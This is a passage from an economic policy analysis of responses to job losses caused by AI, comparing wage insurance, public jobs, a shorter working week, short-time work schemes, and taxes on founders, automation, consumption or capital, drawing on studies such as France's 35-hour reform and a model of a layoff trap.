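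Results elsewhere have been weaker. In the 1990s a Canadian experiment offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment only slightly. German evidence is no more encouraging. Some people also consider the payments unfair, because two people doing the same $40,000 job get different incomes if one of them used to earn more.

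Wage insurance is nonetheless one of the AI industry's preferred policies. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends it alongside training grants, better job matching and tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. He thinks governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of these measures, since AI's productivity gains are likely to offset them. A framework published at the same time (Anthropic, 2026) would start wage insurance immediately, before unemployment rises, and make it more generous if mass unemployment followed. Both proposals would give workers time to adjust. They would also help Anthropic, which sells the technology, avoid a political backlash, but that interest does not weaken the American evidence for wage insurance.

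### Paying employers not to lay people off

The retention incentives that Amodei supports would be multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different roles. Unlike unemployment insurance and wage insurance, these credits could reach workers before they lose their jobs. Evidence suggests that subsidies for shorter hours in recessions save jobs during a temporary shock. Those subsidies also keep weak companies in business, which ties workers to employers with poor prospects.

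The larger difficulty is paying for jobs that were safe anyway. Suppose a company would have laid off 10 of its 100 call-centre staff, and a $5,000 credit for each worker persuades it to keep them all. The credit costs $500,000, or $50,000 for each job saved. Fraud also raises the cost. A similar American tax credit during the pandemic attracted so many false claims that the tax authorities stopped processing new claims in 2023.

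Anthropic has also discussed a proposal by American Compass, a conservative think tank, to redirect existing higher education subsidies to trainee positions with structured training. These would suit the young people who struggle most to get hired, since applicants would not need to have lost a job. Anthropic suggests that taxes on AI use could help pay for such training.

### Do public jobs lead to other jobs?

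Reviews of employment programmes usually rank public jobs last. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 evaluations, mostly from Europe, and found that public jobs did little to improve participants' later chances of ordinary employment and sometimes reduced them. People in such jobs have less time to look for other work, and private employers may not value the experience.

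Some well-designed schemes have done better. From 2009 to 2011, Britain's Future Jobs Fund paid for six-month jobs, mostly with councils and charities, for unemployed people aged 18 to 24. Two years after starting, participants were about 11 percentage points more likely to hold an unsubsidised job than similar young people who had not taken part. The government's evaluators put the net benefit to society at about £7,750 a participant. Participants were not randomly assigned, but the result is better than anything auditors found for the New Deal's subsidised options. The fund is also more relevant to American graduates than the trade programme, which mostly served experienced workers.

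A small Austrian scheme comes closer to guaranteeing work. From 2020 the town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for about a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and felt better, and that long-term unemployment almost disappeared from the town. Each job cost about €30,000 a year, close to what the state already spent on an unemployed person. Only about a hundred people took part, so the scheme could be selective about useful work in a way a national programme could not.

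Public jobs are usually judged by whether people find work afterwards, which makes most sense when there are jobs to move into. If AI left several million people without work for years, public jobs would have to be judged mainly by what people earned and produced in them. A public job costs about $60,000 a year, twice as much as income support, but it may provide care for an older person or a repaired school, while income support produces nothing directly. Casar's model is the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, which employed about 3.3 million people, or 6% of the labour force, at its peak in 1938. The same share today would be about 10 million people, at a cost of around $600 billion a year.

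Edwards suggests starting less ambitiously, by letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits. The jobs could be in an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme, or temporary posts like those for the census. Because the state would save on benefits, a $60,000 job would cost it about $30,000 extra for someone who would otherwise have received the long-term support in the table.

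### When many occupations shrink at once

Almost all this evidence comes from programmes that helped a small share of workers when other jobs were available. A French experiment suggests what might happen on a larger scale. Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young, educated jobseekers who got intensive help across 235 local employment offices. Those who got help found lasting jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not, particularly where jobs were scarce. If AI cut hiring across many office occupations, more training could change who got the remaining jobs without adding many new ones.

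The effects of Chinese imports on American manufacturing towns in the 2000s are also discouraging. Employment there later recovered fully, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs, and few of the workers who had lost theirs returned. Job loss damaged health as well as income, and deaths among experienced men rose sharply in the year after they lost their jobs.

Unlike that shock, AI would affect the same occupations in many places, so towns would be less likely to lose their main employer and their tax base together. But moving elsewhere would help less, because a redundant accounts clerk would face the same problem in the next city. Manning and Aguirre found that the workers most exposed to AI are on average better able to adapt than others, but that there are millions of exceptions, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

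Anthropic accepts these limits, and its framework changes with the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it relies on wage insurance, training and retention credits, and at around 10%, on longer unemployment benefits that start automatically. If unemployment rose beyond the worst rates on record, Anthropic would pay everyone a common minimum, since it is hard to justify paying people in proportion to their old wages for years. It warns that some of the early measures could do harm at that point by tying income to employment when there is too little work. It would also support government limits on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached recession levels, provided the limits applied to every company.

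One concern about longer benefits is that people will stop looking for work. Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. Anthropic cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which extending benefits did little to discourage job search. These findings are compatible. When there are few vacancies, a person who searches harder mostly gets a job that someone else would have taken, so generous benefits cost the economy less than they do in a boom.

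### Does a worker have to prove that AI was to blame?

Congress would have to decide whether to help only people who lost their jobs to AI or everyone who is out of work. Limiting help to the first group ties the money to the reason for the tax and keeps the cost down, but it would be hard to determine who qualifies. Investigators for the trade programme looked at imports and factory closures, which leave fairly clear evidence, and still disagreed often enough for Hyman to treat approval as partly a matter of luck. Layoffs caused by AI would be harder to identify, because thousands of companies use AI software for many different purposes, and an employer can lay people off because of AI, interest rates and a lost contract all at once.

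Employers could also influence who qualifies. If a company had to certify that AI had replaced a worker, it might refuse for fear of bad publicity, or agree because certification would make the layoff cheaper. A worker who lost a job because their employer's competitor used AI would have even less evidence, since the employer might never have bought any AI itself.

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu would keep a special scheme for people displaced by AI, with longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, an income guarantee would replace it, regardless of why people had lost their jobs. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise that would require signs of structural change but not proof of why each person lost their job. The signs would be a mass layoff, an occupation with falling employment or a large loss of earnings in the next job. The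 occupation test would miss some of the people who are having trouble now, because total employment in the American jobs most exposed to AI has grown since 2022, even though fewer young people work in them.

Unemployment insurance already covers laid-off workers whether or not technology caused the layoff, and Equitable Growth, a research group in Washington, wants policymakers to strengthen such programmes now. But the system leaves out most freelancers and nearly everyone looking for a first job. Anthropic proposes to fill part of the gap once unemployment nears 10%, with monthly payments to new workers who can show they have searched for work for a while without success.

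Charging employers for layoffs would be another way to make those who displace workers bear the cost. American companies already pay more unemployment tax after they lay people off. Caps limit the increase, so those with the most layoffs don't pay the full cost, according to AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*. If the caps were raised, a bank that automated its call centre and laid off the staff would pay more, whereas a tax on AI founders would not charge the bank. Higher caps would also penalise companies that laid people off because they were failing, and might make employers more cautious about hiring.

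For wage insurance, requiring proof that AI caused a job loss may not be worth the trouble. Between 2021 and 2023, about 2.6 million Americans, or around 870,000 a year, lost jobs they had held for at least three years when their employer closed, moved or cut positions. If all of them drew the full $10,000, the scheme would cost less than $9 billion a year before any savings on benefits. Many would claim much less or nothing because their next job paid as well or nearly as well as the last. A simple rule about time in the job would then cover people displaced by AI without anyone having to identify them. Income support at $30,000 a year is different because a mistake would cost six times as much and the payments could last for years.

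## Could the money pay for a shorter working week?

Governments could also use the money to shorten the working week, so that employers who need less labour cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) that 40% unemployment and a three-day week amount to the same thing. If 60 people out of 100 work 40 hours a week and the rest have no job, the group works 2,400 hours, the same as if all 100 worked 24 hours each. The two differ in who gets paid, and a shorter week protects people's incomes only if someone covers the pay for the hours they no longer work.

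### Who pays for the fifth day?

An employee who earns $60,000 a year for a 40-hour week costs about $28.85 an hour. If the week falls to 32 hours and the pay stays the same, the hourly cost rises by 25%, to $36.06. The employee would have to produce 25% more in each hour for the employer's costs to stay level. If output per hour rises by less than that, the employer can accept lower profits, charge customers more or hold back future pay rises. Otherwise the state can make up the difference with a subsidy:

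Subsidy = pay × (1 − 0.8 × output per hour as a multiple of its old level)

| Rise in output per hour | Weekly output compared with before | Subsidy per worker a year | For 10 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $12,000 | $120 billion |
| 10% | 88% | $7,200 | $72 billion |
| 20% | 96% | $2,400 | $24 billion |
| 25% | 100% | None | None |

By the lowest estimate, the Sanders wealth tax would raise about $230 billion a year, enough to cover the highest cost in the table, but the bill commits that money to other uses. The House tax on AI companies might raise about $3 billion at first, which would pay for a shorter week for 250,000 workers.

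The $120 billion would keep employers' costs per unit of output unchanged, but they would produce a fifth less. To make up the lost hours, they would have to hire another 2.5 million people on the same terms. Subsidising the new staff too would bring the total to $150 billion, or $60,000 for each new job, the same as a public job would cost.

Productivity growth could remove the need for a subsidy, though slowly. Output per hour in the United States grew by roughly 3% a year between 1947 and 1973 (Baker, 2026, *On the Money*). At that rate, a 25% increase would take seven and a half years, and workers would get no pay rises above inflation in the meantime because the whole gain would go into shorter hours. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, estimates that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million American workers, or 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a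 decade (reported in Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring...*). Baker doubts that AI will raise productivity so quickly.

### Sanders, OpenAI and Santens

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced their Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in September 2026. Employers currently must pay most hourly workers time and a half for anything over 40 hours a week. The bill would lower that threshold by two hours a year until it reached 32 (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*). Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in one day, and double pay after 12. They could not reduce anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

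These rules would make hiring cheaper than overtime. Suppose four employees, each earning $60,000 a year, give up one day a week, leaving 32 hours to fill. A fifth employee on the same terms would cost $60,000 a year, plus $8,000 to $20,000 for health cover. Filling the same hours with overtime would cost $90,000 a year, if the protected weekly pay counts as pay for 32 hours. But an employer could leave the hours unfilled. To keep costs per unit from rising over a four-year transition, output per hour would have to grow by about 5.7% a year, nearly twice the rate of the post-war boom.

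The bill leaves this problem to employers. Sanders's earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024), contains no tax or subsidy, and the reintroduced bill relies on the same overtime rules. It would mainly affect hourly staff in industries such as hospitality, transport, construction and retail, according to a summary from Mark Takano's House office, *32-Hour Workweek Act*. Many salaried lawyers, analysts and software developers, whose work AI may affect most, would get no new right to shorter hours.

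OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests that governments encourage employers and unions to run temporary trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut, provided that output and service do not fall, as NDTV reported. An employer who could not fit the work into four days would go back to five. Otherwise, employers could make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up the hours as paid leave. The paper also proposes higher taxes on capital and a public wealth fund, but Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, describes them as separate ideas, and none of the revenue is tied to the shorter week. OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory".

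Only Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for a universal basic income, ties the shorter week to a tax. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax...* (Santens, 2026) proposes taxing automation to make companies pay for the consumer spending lost when they cut jobs. A company could avoid the tax by sharing its gains from AI through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices, or a dividend for the workers it displaced.

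The tax would have to be high to change a company's choice. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 25% at a call centre with 100 staff, each paid $60,000 a year. The company can dismiss 20 of them and save $1.2 million a year, or give all 100 a four-day week on full pay and save nothing. Leaving aside severance pay and the value of loyal staff, it would choose the four-day week only if the tax on automating the 20 jobs were more than $1.2 million, or $60,000 a job. A company might also avoid the tax by dismissing the 20 people and passing some of the saving on to customers through lower prices. If most companies did move to a four-day week, the tax would raise little for anyone who had already lost a job.

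### What France's 35-hour week cost

France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 without cutting pay, which raised hourly pay by 11.4%. The government announced the change in 1998, hoping employers would share the work among more people. The law applied to firms with at least 20 employees from 2000 and to smaller ones from 2002. Firms that signed an agreement to cut hours could claim payroll tax cuts for their low-paid staff.

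Carry, Montialoux and colleagues used the two-year gap to measure the reform's effects in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (2026). They compared firms that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with firms that had 10 to 18, following both groups from 1994 to 2001. They used differences in how many full-time and low-paid staff each firm had to separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts.

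| | Shorter week alone (estimated) | Shorter week with tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −4% | No change |
| Total hours worked | −9.5% | −6% |
| Output | −1.6% | −1% |

Even with the subsidy, the number of jobs stayed the same and people worked less. Output fell much less than hours did, partly because firms became about 2% more productive. The estimates in the first column are less certain than those in the second, because every group of firms that cut hours also had access to the tax cuts. But employment fell by a similar 4% in firms that had many full-time staff and could claim little tax relief.

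The tax cuts cost 63% of a year's wage for each job they saved, before counting savings on benefits. On a $60,000 job that would be $37,800, which is more than a year of income support at $30,000 and less than a public job. Workers bore much of the remaining cost, as about 70% of the lost output came out of the total pay of lower-skilled employees and 30% out of profits. Roussille, Carry and colleagues (2026) also find in *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* that firms hired enough higher-skilled staff to make up for that group's shorter hours, while lower-skilled workers lost jobs and earnings.

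Earlier French estimates were more favourable. The government credited shorter hours and the accompanying tax cuts with 300,000 new jobs between 1996 and 2001, according to Eurofound's *Government issues assessment of 35-hour week legislation*. The economist Eric Heyer puts the figure at 350,000 in *Has the 35-hour work week really “weighed down” the French economy?* He calculates that the extra tax relief cost €12.5 billion a year, but only €3 billion after the new jobs had brought in more tax and reduced spending on unemployment benefits.

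The government's count came from comparing firms that switched to 35 hours with firms that stayed at 39. *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* explains that many of the early switchers had volunteered, and that a 1996 law had paid large subsidies to firms that created jobs as they cut hours. Those firms might well have grown faster even without the shorter week. Estevão and Sá (2008), who compared employees of large and small firms before and after the law, also found no change in total employment, and found that firms let go of workers who had become more expensive. This evidence is stronger than the government's count. If the reform created no jobs overall, most of the savings that Heyer subtracts did not happen.

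The subsidy also continued after firms no longer had to shorten hours to receive it. According to Heyer, a 2003 law let French firms use overtime to go back to 39 hours and extended the payroll tax relief to all firms, whatever hours their staff worked.

Few governments have paid employers to shorten the week. Carry and colleagues list 11 countries that have cut weekly hours without cutting pay since 1983, and only France and Belgium added payroll tax cuts. Most started from a longer week, as Mexico did when it adopted a cut from 48 hours to 40 in 2026, and none went below 35. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay would raise hourly pay by more than twice as much as the French reform did.

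### Trials among employers who volunteered

Trials of a four-day week have gone much better. Schor and her colleagues studied 245 organisations with 8,700 employees in eight countries, according to a book review by Goldberg (2025). Employees worked 80% of their former hours for full pay and had to maintain their output. Each trial began with two months of reorganising work to remove low-value tasks, and only 20 employers had dropped the four-day week after a year, according to Meeropol (2026). The trials grew out of a 2018 experiment at Perpetual Guardian, a New Zealand finance company. Its owner had read that office workers did only a few hours of real work a day, so he gave his employees a day off each week, and productivity held up (*The Four-Day Workweek*, New Labor Forum).

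The results are weak evidence of what would happen if a law required every employer to do the same, because employers who could not see how to fit five days' work into four had little reason to volunteer, and the organisations that took part largely judged their own productivity. Many also cut hours by less than a fifth. In a 2022 British pilot with 61 companies, average hours fell from 38 to 34, so output per hour had to rise by about 12% to maintain output, rather than the 25% that a full one-fifth cut would require.

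Office staff can save time by dropping meetings, but a bus driver or a care assistant has to be present for the whole shift. If each works a fifth less, the employer must hire more people or provide less service. The Sanders bill would apply to hourly jobs like these, so employers under the bill would probably find it harder to maintain output than those in the trials did.

AI could free up time in offices, but employees don't automatically get that time off. Fortune describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, in which technology workers who used AI felt more capable but also busier and less able to disconnect from work.

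### When sharing work saves jobs

The idea of spreading work among more people assumes that the amount of work is fixed, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. When an hour of labour costs more, employers buy fewer hours, as they did in France. Each extra employee also adds costs that don't depend on hours, such as recruitment and health cover. Skills matter too, since a dismissed accounts clerk cannot fill the hours that a nurse gives up. The amount of work can also grow over time. Baker points out that fast productivity growth after the Second World War brought higher wages and living standards instead of mass unemployment.

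Sharing work is more likely to prevent layoffs when the shortage of work is temporary and hourly costs do not rise. Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, keeps hourly costs from rising because the employer pays only for the hours people work. The state replaces 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% for parents. Someone who takes home €2,000 a month and drops to half-time would get €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the state.

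About 1.5 million Germans were on the scheme at its peak in 2009. Output fell by about 5% that year, but unemployment barely rose. Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn, economists at the OECD, estimated that the scheme had saved more than 200,000 jobs. That is far fewer than 1.5 million, so employers would probably have kept most of these workers anyway. Many employers had struggled to find skilled staff before the recession and wanted to keep the ones they had, and many employees had saved up overtime that they could take as time off.

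A similar scheme in the United States would cost no more than supporting people who had lost their jobs. If an employer needed a fifth less work from five employees who each earn $60,000 a year, it could dismiss one of them, and income support at half the old wage would cost the state $30,000 a year. Alternatively, all five could work one day less a week. Each would lose $12,000 a year in pay, and replacing half of that would cost the state $6,000 a person, the same $30,000 in total. Nobody would lose their job or their employer's health cover, but each of the five would be $6,000 a year worse off. About half of American states already run small schemes of this kind through unemployment insurance.

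The calculation holds as long as the employer wants the work done. If AI permanently takes over a call centre's calls, the state could pay for years to preserve jobs that the employer would cut as soon as the subsidy ended. Short-time work suits a company that is still learning how much AI can do, or one that can shrink as people retire, because it gives staff time to train for other jobs while still employed.

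## Is a tax on founders better than other ways to share the gains?

A shorter working week needs funding, as retraining and income support do, but governments could raise the money without taxing founders specifically. They could tax each job that a company automates, all income from capital, or everything people buy. Supporters of a tax on founders argue that founders hold much of the gain from AI and gained part of it through luck or market power. They also argue that AI companies trained their models on other people's work and that great wealth buys political power.

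### How much of the gain do founders hold?

A small group owns most American shares. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites estimates of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for listed shares. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

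Founders own only part of their companies. Jensen Huang owns 3.8% of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg 13.6% of Meta, so other shareholders receive most of any rise in those companies' value. A tax on all income from capital would also reach those shareholders, along with the shareholders of a bank that automates its call centre.

Competition could shrink the founders' share further. Suppose AI does work that used to cost an employer $60,000 a year. The developer charges $10,000 and spends $4,000 running the system, so it makes $6,000 and the employer saves $50,000. If rivals push the price down to $5,000, the developer makes $1,000 and the employer saves $55,000, some of which it may pass on to its customers through lower prices. Most past innovation followed this pattern. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that producers kept about 2% of the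 value that innovation created between 1948 and 2001. That figure is an average for the whole economy, and a company with few rivals can keep much more.

Growiec and colleagues expect the AI developers' share of income to fade for another reason. A company can copy software onto any computer it has, so once AI could do every essential task, hardware would be the scarce input. In their model, nearly all income then goes to the owners of computing equipment and robots, although the developers' share may rise sharply first. A token tax would therefore reduce inequality sharply at the start and have less effect over time. The model is theoretical and puts no dates or amounts on these changes. If it is right, a tax on the founders of AI laboratories could miss the people who gain most.

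### Luck, other people's work and political power

In economics, a rent is profit above what a person needed to start or continue an activity. If a founder made $10 billion from a company but would have started it for $100 million, the other $9.9 billion is rent, and a government could tax it without changing what the founder did. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing rents heavily wherever officials can identify them.

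Windfall profits are hard to identify because success after a risky investment looks like luck. If investors back ten start-ups and nine fail, the tenth's large profit may do little more than cover the losses on the rest. Taxing that profit without refunding the losses can make the whole investment not worth making. A tax that starts at $1 billion has the same bias against risky investment, since it applies only to the winners. Where the profit comes from market power, stronger competition law could instead pass it to customers through lower prices.

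The argument that AI companies owe something for their training data supports claims on the companies more than a tax on their founders. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion tokens, equal to a few million books, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Many of the people who wrote that material did not agree to its use and were not paid. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use, so for now the claim is more moral than legal. It supports payments to writers and artists, or a public stake in the companies that used their work. It does not explain why Huang, whose company sells chips, should pay, or why a displaced call-centre worker should receive more than a novelist.

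The political argument does apply to founders, since it concerns the size of their fortunes and not where the money came from. But a small tax would do little to shrink those fortunes. A one-time 5% tax on Elon Musk's $833 billion would leave him with $791 billion. Sanders' annual tax would take about 15 years to reduce a fortune to half of what it would otherwise have been. Limits on political spending would be more direct, but the Supreme Court has struck down many of them since 2010.

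### Would founders start fewer companies?

Opponents warn that a tax on success discourages people from founding companies and investors from backing them. But someone who reaches $10 billion under the Sanders tax might have $5 billion after 15 years, which is still a very large reward. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) uses records of 1.2 million American inventors to build a model of career choice. It concludes that lower top tax rates would add little innovation, because the most important inventors earn so much that tax hardly affects their choice of career.

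Other evidence shows more harm. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues (2022), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, found that higher personal and corporate income taxes in American states reduced the number of patents, though not their average quality. Part of the loss was innovation that moved to another state, so a national tax would do less damage than the state figures suggest. An earlier study of several countries, by Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, found that when the share of income star inventors kept after tax rose by 10%, the number of foreign stars in a country rose by about 10% and the number of domestic stars by only 0.3%. The foreign figure matters here because many American technology companies have immigrant founders.

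Taxes on companies affect investment more clearly. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) reviews earlier research and reports that investment typically rises by 5% to 10% when the share of returns that a company keeps rises by 10%, though some recent estimates are nearer 15%. It also cites a study of American counties that found workers bore about 35% of the cost of corporate taxes, through lower pay and fewer jobs. A tax on companies may therefore fall partly on the people it is meant to help.

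These studies cover income and corporate taxes, not an annual tax on a billionaire's shares, so they are indirect evidence. They suggest that a tax on founders' fortunes would do modest harm to innovation. The 50% equity levy would probably do more harm, because it takes half of every investor's stake at once. The wealth tax also treats the founders of a supermarket chain and an AI laboratory alike, which avoids the complaint that a tax on AI alone unfairly exempts a supermarket that replaced its cashiers with self-checkout machines.

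### The layoff trap

A tax on founders' fortunes gives employers no reason to keep their staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that employers need one, because competition pushes them to automate more than is good even for their own profits. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then spends less, and the lost sales fall on every company in the market:

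Lost sales per automated job = wage × share of the wage that nothing replaces × share of income that workers spend in the industry

The paper illustrates the mechanism with an industry of seven companies, each with 100 jobs that pay $60,000. AI can do each job for $18,000. Laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Automating one job saves the company $42,000 and reduces the industry's sales by $21,000 ($60,000 × 0.7 × 0.5). The company that automates loses only a seventh of those sales, or $3,000.

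Suppose the annual cost of integrating AI rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest job to $60,000 for the hardest. Each company then automates 65 jobs, stopping when the next would cost $39,000 to integrate. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $21,000 of lost sales and each stop at 35.

| Result for each company | Companies decide together | Companies compete |
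|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 35 | 65 |
| Change in annual profit | +$367,500 | +$97,500 |
| Pay its workers lose, after replacement | $1.47 million | $2.73 million |

Owners and workers both do worse when the companies compete, but no company can fix this alone. One that stopped at 35 while its rivals went on to 65 would make $270,000 a year less than if it had joined them. An agreement between the companies would also fail, because each would gain by breaking it.

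Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the lost sales that fall on rivals:

Tax per automated job = lost sales × (1 − 1 ÷ number of companies)

In the example, the tax is $18,000 a year, the same as the price of the AI, and it brings each company back to 35 automated jobs. The 3% tax in the House bill would add $540.

Income support alone would not slow the layoffs. A universal basic income goes to people with and without jobs, so it raises total spending without changing what a company gains from the next layoff. A tax on profits has no effect on layoffs either, because a company that keeps 70% of its profit still gains most by maximizing profit. A wealth tax on the owners has no effect for the same reason.

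Spending the revenue on displaced workers would help more. If wage insurance and other support replaced 60% of lost pay instead of 30%, each automated job would cost the industry $12,000 in sales. Companies would still automate about 67 jobs each, but the layoffs would do less damage, and the best number for the industry would rise to 50.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one industry, identical companies, fixed wages and a single period, and its owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem usually shrinks but remains. The assumption about owners' spending matters most. In the example, the excess automation would disappear if owners used half of the money they saved to buy the industry's products. The model also leaves out investment and central banks. Companies may use saved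 wages to build factories and data centres, which creates demand, and central banks can revive spending by cutting interest rates.

The paper describes a weakness in the economy that AI could expose, not a crisis that has begun. The sign of it would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs instead, the same model would support subsidizing automation. It also predicts the most excess automation in industries with many competing companies, since a monopolist would bear all the lost sales itself. A tax based on this theory would therefore fall more on thousands of ordinary employers than on the founders of dominant technology companies. Officials would have to count automated jobs from payroll and purchasing records, and employers could avoid the tax by moving the work abroad.

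### What economists say about robot taxes

Economists have traditionally opposed taxes on machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not tax the goods companies use in production, because doing so wastes resources. Later research on robots has looked at cases where other taxes are insufficient.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) studies older workers in routine jobs who cannot change occupation. The government can see what people earn but not how skilled they are, so generous help for low earners may tempt highly skilled people to work fewer hours and claim it too. A robot tax reduces this temptation by raising routine workers' wages relative to those of other workers. In the paper's 2020 version, the best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to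 zero, because the older workers have retired and younger people can choose other occupations.

The argument applies poorly to AI because, in the United States, the workers whose employment has suffered most in exposed occupations are in their early twenties and have the most time to change careers. The paper also rejects Bill Gates's reason for a robot tax, which is to replace lost taxes on wages, because automation raises total output and tax revenue in its model.

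MIT economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used measured changes in wages to estimate that the best tax on a robot is between 1% and 3.7% of its value (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). One study they drew on found that an extra industrial robot for every 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Werning says people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Costinot and Werning add in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises, because each additional robot may affect wages less.

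Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to supporting a substantial tax. They estimate an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on American labour, compared with about 10% on software and equipment in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They think the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, which would raise employment by 4%, or roughly 6.5 million jobs. If Congress could not change those taxes, they would add an automation tax of about 10%, which would raise employment by 1.1%, or nearly 2 million jobs.

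Their automation tax would block only projects that save less than 10%. They support it because barely profitable automation displaces people and adds little output. Under the tax, an employer would keep a $60,000 worker if a machine could do the job for $56,000, but would still replace the worker with an AI system that could do it for $18,000. The Tax Foundation objects that the case for the tax leaves out the useful work that cashiers, for example, can do once machines take over the checkout.

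Whether to tax AI may also depend on whose wages it lowers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should subsidise AI as long as office workers remain better off than manual workers, because AI narrows the gap, but should tax it once office workers start wanting to switch to manual jobs.

### Taxing what people spend

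Korinek and Lockwood look further ahead, to an economy in which AI takes over most work. Wage taxes would then raise less. The most that a tax on wages can collect, as a share of national output, is:

Maximum revenue = labour's share ÷ (1 + response of working hours × labour's share)

With a response of 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% to 18% of output when labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 20%.

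They would tax consumption instead, because that does not penalise saving. A consumption tax takes the same share of people's money whether they spend it now or in 30 years. A 2% annual wealth tax takes 18% of savings held for ten years and 45% of those held for thirty. A consumption tax also reaches founders who live on loans. If the founder in the opening example borrowed $100 million and spent it all, a 25% tax on purchases would collect $20 million, while income tax would collect nothing.

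The consumption tax would leave $9.9 billion of the same founder's wealth untaxed, and a 5% wealth tax would take $495 million of that. In theory, the consumption tax would be collected later, when the heirs spend the money. But wealth that a family keeps to control a company or influence politics may never be spent, so the consumption tax may never apply to it.

A consumption tax can raise far more than a tax on founders. American consumption is about two-thirds of national output, or roughly $20 trillion a year, so each percentage point of tax would raise up to $200 billion. Two points could match the first-year estimate for the Sanders wealth tax, although exemptions for items such as rent and health care could halve the revenue. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax would fall most heavily on them unless the government returned the money. A 5% tax on all consumption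 would raise about $1 trillion, or $3,000 a person. If the government returned that money equally, someone who spent $30,000 a year would pay $1,500 in tax and receive $3,000.

Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to households' purchases and exempt businesses, so that companies could use AI wherever it is efficient. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead charge businesses that replace workers. The proposals differ because Korinek and Lockwood set out to raise revenue and left the steering of technology to other work. According to the editor's note to Korinek and Lockwood's paper, Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input into the paper.

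Their advice changes again for a more distant future in which a few owners who already have all they want, or AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything they earn. A consumption tax would miss that wealth, so they would tax AI capital directly, at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. This would look much like an annual wealth tax on founders. Today's founders also reinvest most of their fortunes, but their capital still creates work for other people, which it would no longer do in that future.

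### Public ownership as insurance

Governments could also share the gains by owning part of the companies. Korinek and Lockwood see a public fund as insurance, because it would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if AI came to dominate the economy. Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a right to part of the income from capital. They insist that people should not be able to sell their holdings, because otherwise a few buyers would soon own most of them. Altman's 2021 plan would have let people sell their holdings.

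A fund that bought shares at market prices would not penalize investors as the 50% levy would, but it would need money up front and would have to buy before prices reflected the full gain. Growiec and colleagues expect broad ownership to face less evasion than high taxes on capital income, although both work better if countries act together.

### The taxes side by side

The table compares the main options. The equity levy figure is based on assumed dividends of 0.5% of company value, and the corporate tax figure is based on a 2024 Congressional Budget Office estimate.

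| Tax | Revenue a year | Effect on automation | Effect on innovation | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
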